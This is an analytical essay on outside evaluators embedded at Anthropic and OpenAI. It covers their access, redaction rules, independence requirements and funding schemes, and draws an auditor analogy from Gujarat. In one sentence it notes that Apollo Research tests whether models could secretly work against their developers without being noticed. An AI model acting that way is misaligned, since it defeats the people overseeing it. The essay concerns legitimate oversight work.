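An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with access much like an employee's. Anthropic's Amodei said in September 2026 that such evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, found that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as October 5. The report's sources said the talks with Anthropic had changed by October 8. Anthropic responded that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

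CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms Anthropic announced a week later. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction if it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

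The right to object in public is valuable because a company that removed something embarrassing would risk a public complaint from the people who had read it. But METR would have to be willing to make that complaint while its staff were in the company's offices and it hoped to keep them there.

Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic has three levels of access, and groups at the lowest level need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at that level and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. Starting a new partner on a small project may be sensible, but it also makes SecureBio's future access depend on the company whose work it is judging.

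Anthropic says its evaluators must own no shares in the company and must not depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR can meet the requirement about shares. But its team is harder to call operationally independent, because it works on Anthropic's computers and needs Anthropic's permission for access. METR has at least separated the six evaluators from its other staff. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing, which protects Anthropic's secrets and keeps those colleagues from influencing the team's work in detail.

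OpenAI signed agreements in November with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of groups but argued that the terms fell short of Sam Altman's earlier promise of employee-level access. Each group has a defined subject. Apollo, for example, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

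Apollo has published more of its terms than most evaluators. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. The weak point is information that Apollo learns only from talking to employees, which it can't publish unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. A reader of the final report would therefore know that something was missing and roughly how much it mattered.

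Under both companies' schemes, the company chooses its evaluators. An AI company could pick an honest evaluator whose methods tend to find few problems, much as drug companies funded the cardiologists whose quick tests suited them. Nobody has shown that Anthropic or OpenAI has done this, and METR would have been a strange choice for that purpose after its review in May. But this could become more of a problem as companies get more evaluators to choose from.

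The law has so far done more to require disclosure than to regulate who chooses the evaluators. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they use outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risks, and how involved those evaluators were in assessing each new frontier model. This makes it harder for a company to exaggerate how much outside scrutiny it has had. However, the act doesn't require companies to hire outside evaluators, and it sets no standard of independence for those they do hire.

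### Who else could pay?

METR can refuse company money because it has donors, and most evaluators don't have $71 million in commitments. Apollo Research instead generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a fair market price. It refuses work where the fee depends on the result, takes no separate grants or investments from those companies, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. These rules stop a company from paying for a particular result, but the company can still hire a different evaluator next time.

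Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, because philanthropy is too unpredictable to support enough evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum would start the fund by bringing its founding members together. An evaluator could then annoy one company without losing its income. But all the companies would probably prefer a lenient evaluator to a strict one, which makes it awkward for an industry body to decide which evaluators to hire.

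An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report. Industrial plants there had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors, who regularly reported that plants were just within the legal limit when they weren't. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied a reform in which the auditors of randomly selected plants were assigned at random, were paid a fixed fee from a common pool, and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

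The reform changed several things together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the common pool. A measurement of chimney smoke is also far easier to check than a judgement about whether an AI system might deceive its makers. But changing who picked, paid and checked the auditors made a very large difference, even though they were already supposed to be honest and qualified. The equivalent for AI companies would be a fund whose managers, rather than the companies, assigned the evaluators and sometimes sent a second team to repeat the work.

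Random assignment needs a supply of competent evaluators, and very few groups could replace METR. The fund's managers would also have to avoid judging applicants mainly by their past access, because doing so could strengthen a bias that companies had already created, as in Holman and Bruner's simulations.

Governments could pay for evaluators or do the work themselves, and METR already has a little money from the British government and the European Union. Unlike a donor, a government can pass a law that requires access, so public evaluators need not depend on companies inviting them back. But governments have their own interests. The UK wants AI companies to invest there, and White's letter refusing Byrne's request ended by praising Anthropic's partnership with the British government. In the United States, an administration that had called warnings about AI a hoax would choose the evaluators,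 or the officials who choose them.
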